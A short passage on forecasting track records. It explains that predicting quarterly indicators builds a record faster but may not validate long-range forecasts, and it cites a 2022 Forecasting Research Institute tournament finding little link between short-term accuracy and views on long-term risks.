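Forecasters can build a record faster by also predicting each quarter's indicators. The six indicators in the schedule would give up to 18 predictions a year, though many would turn out right or wrong together. A good record would show that a forecaster understands the measurements, but it might not show that their forecast for 2029 is right. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks.
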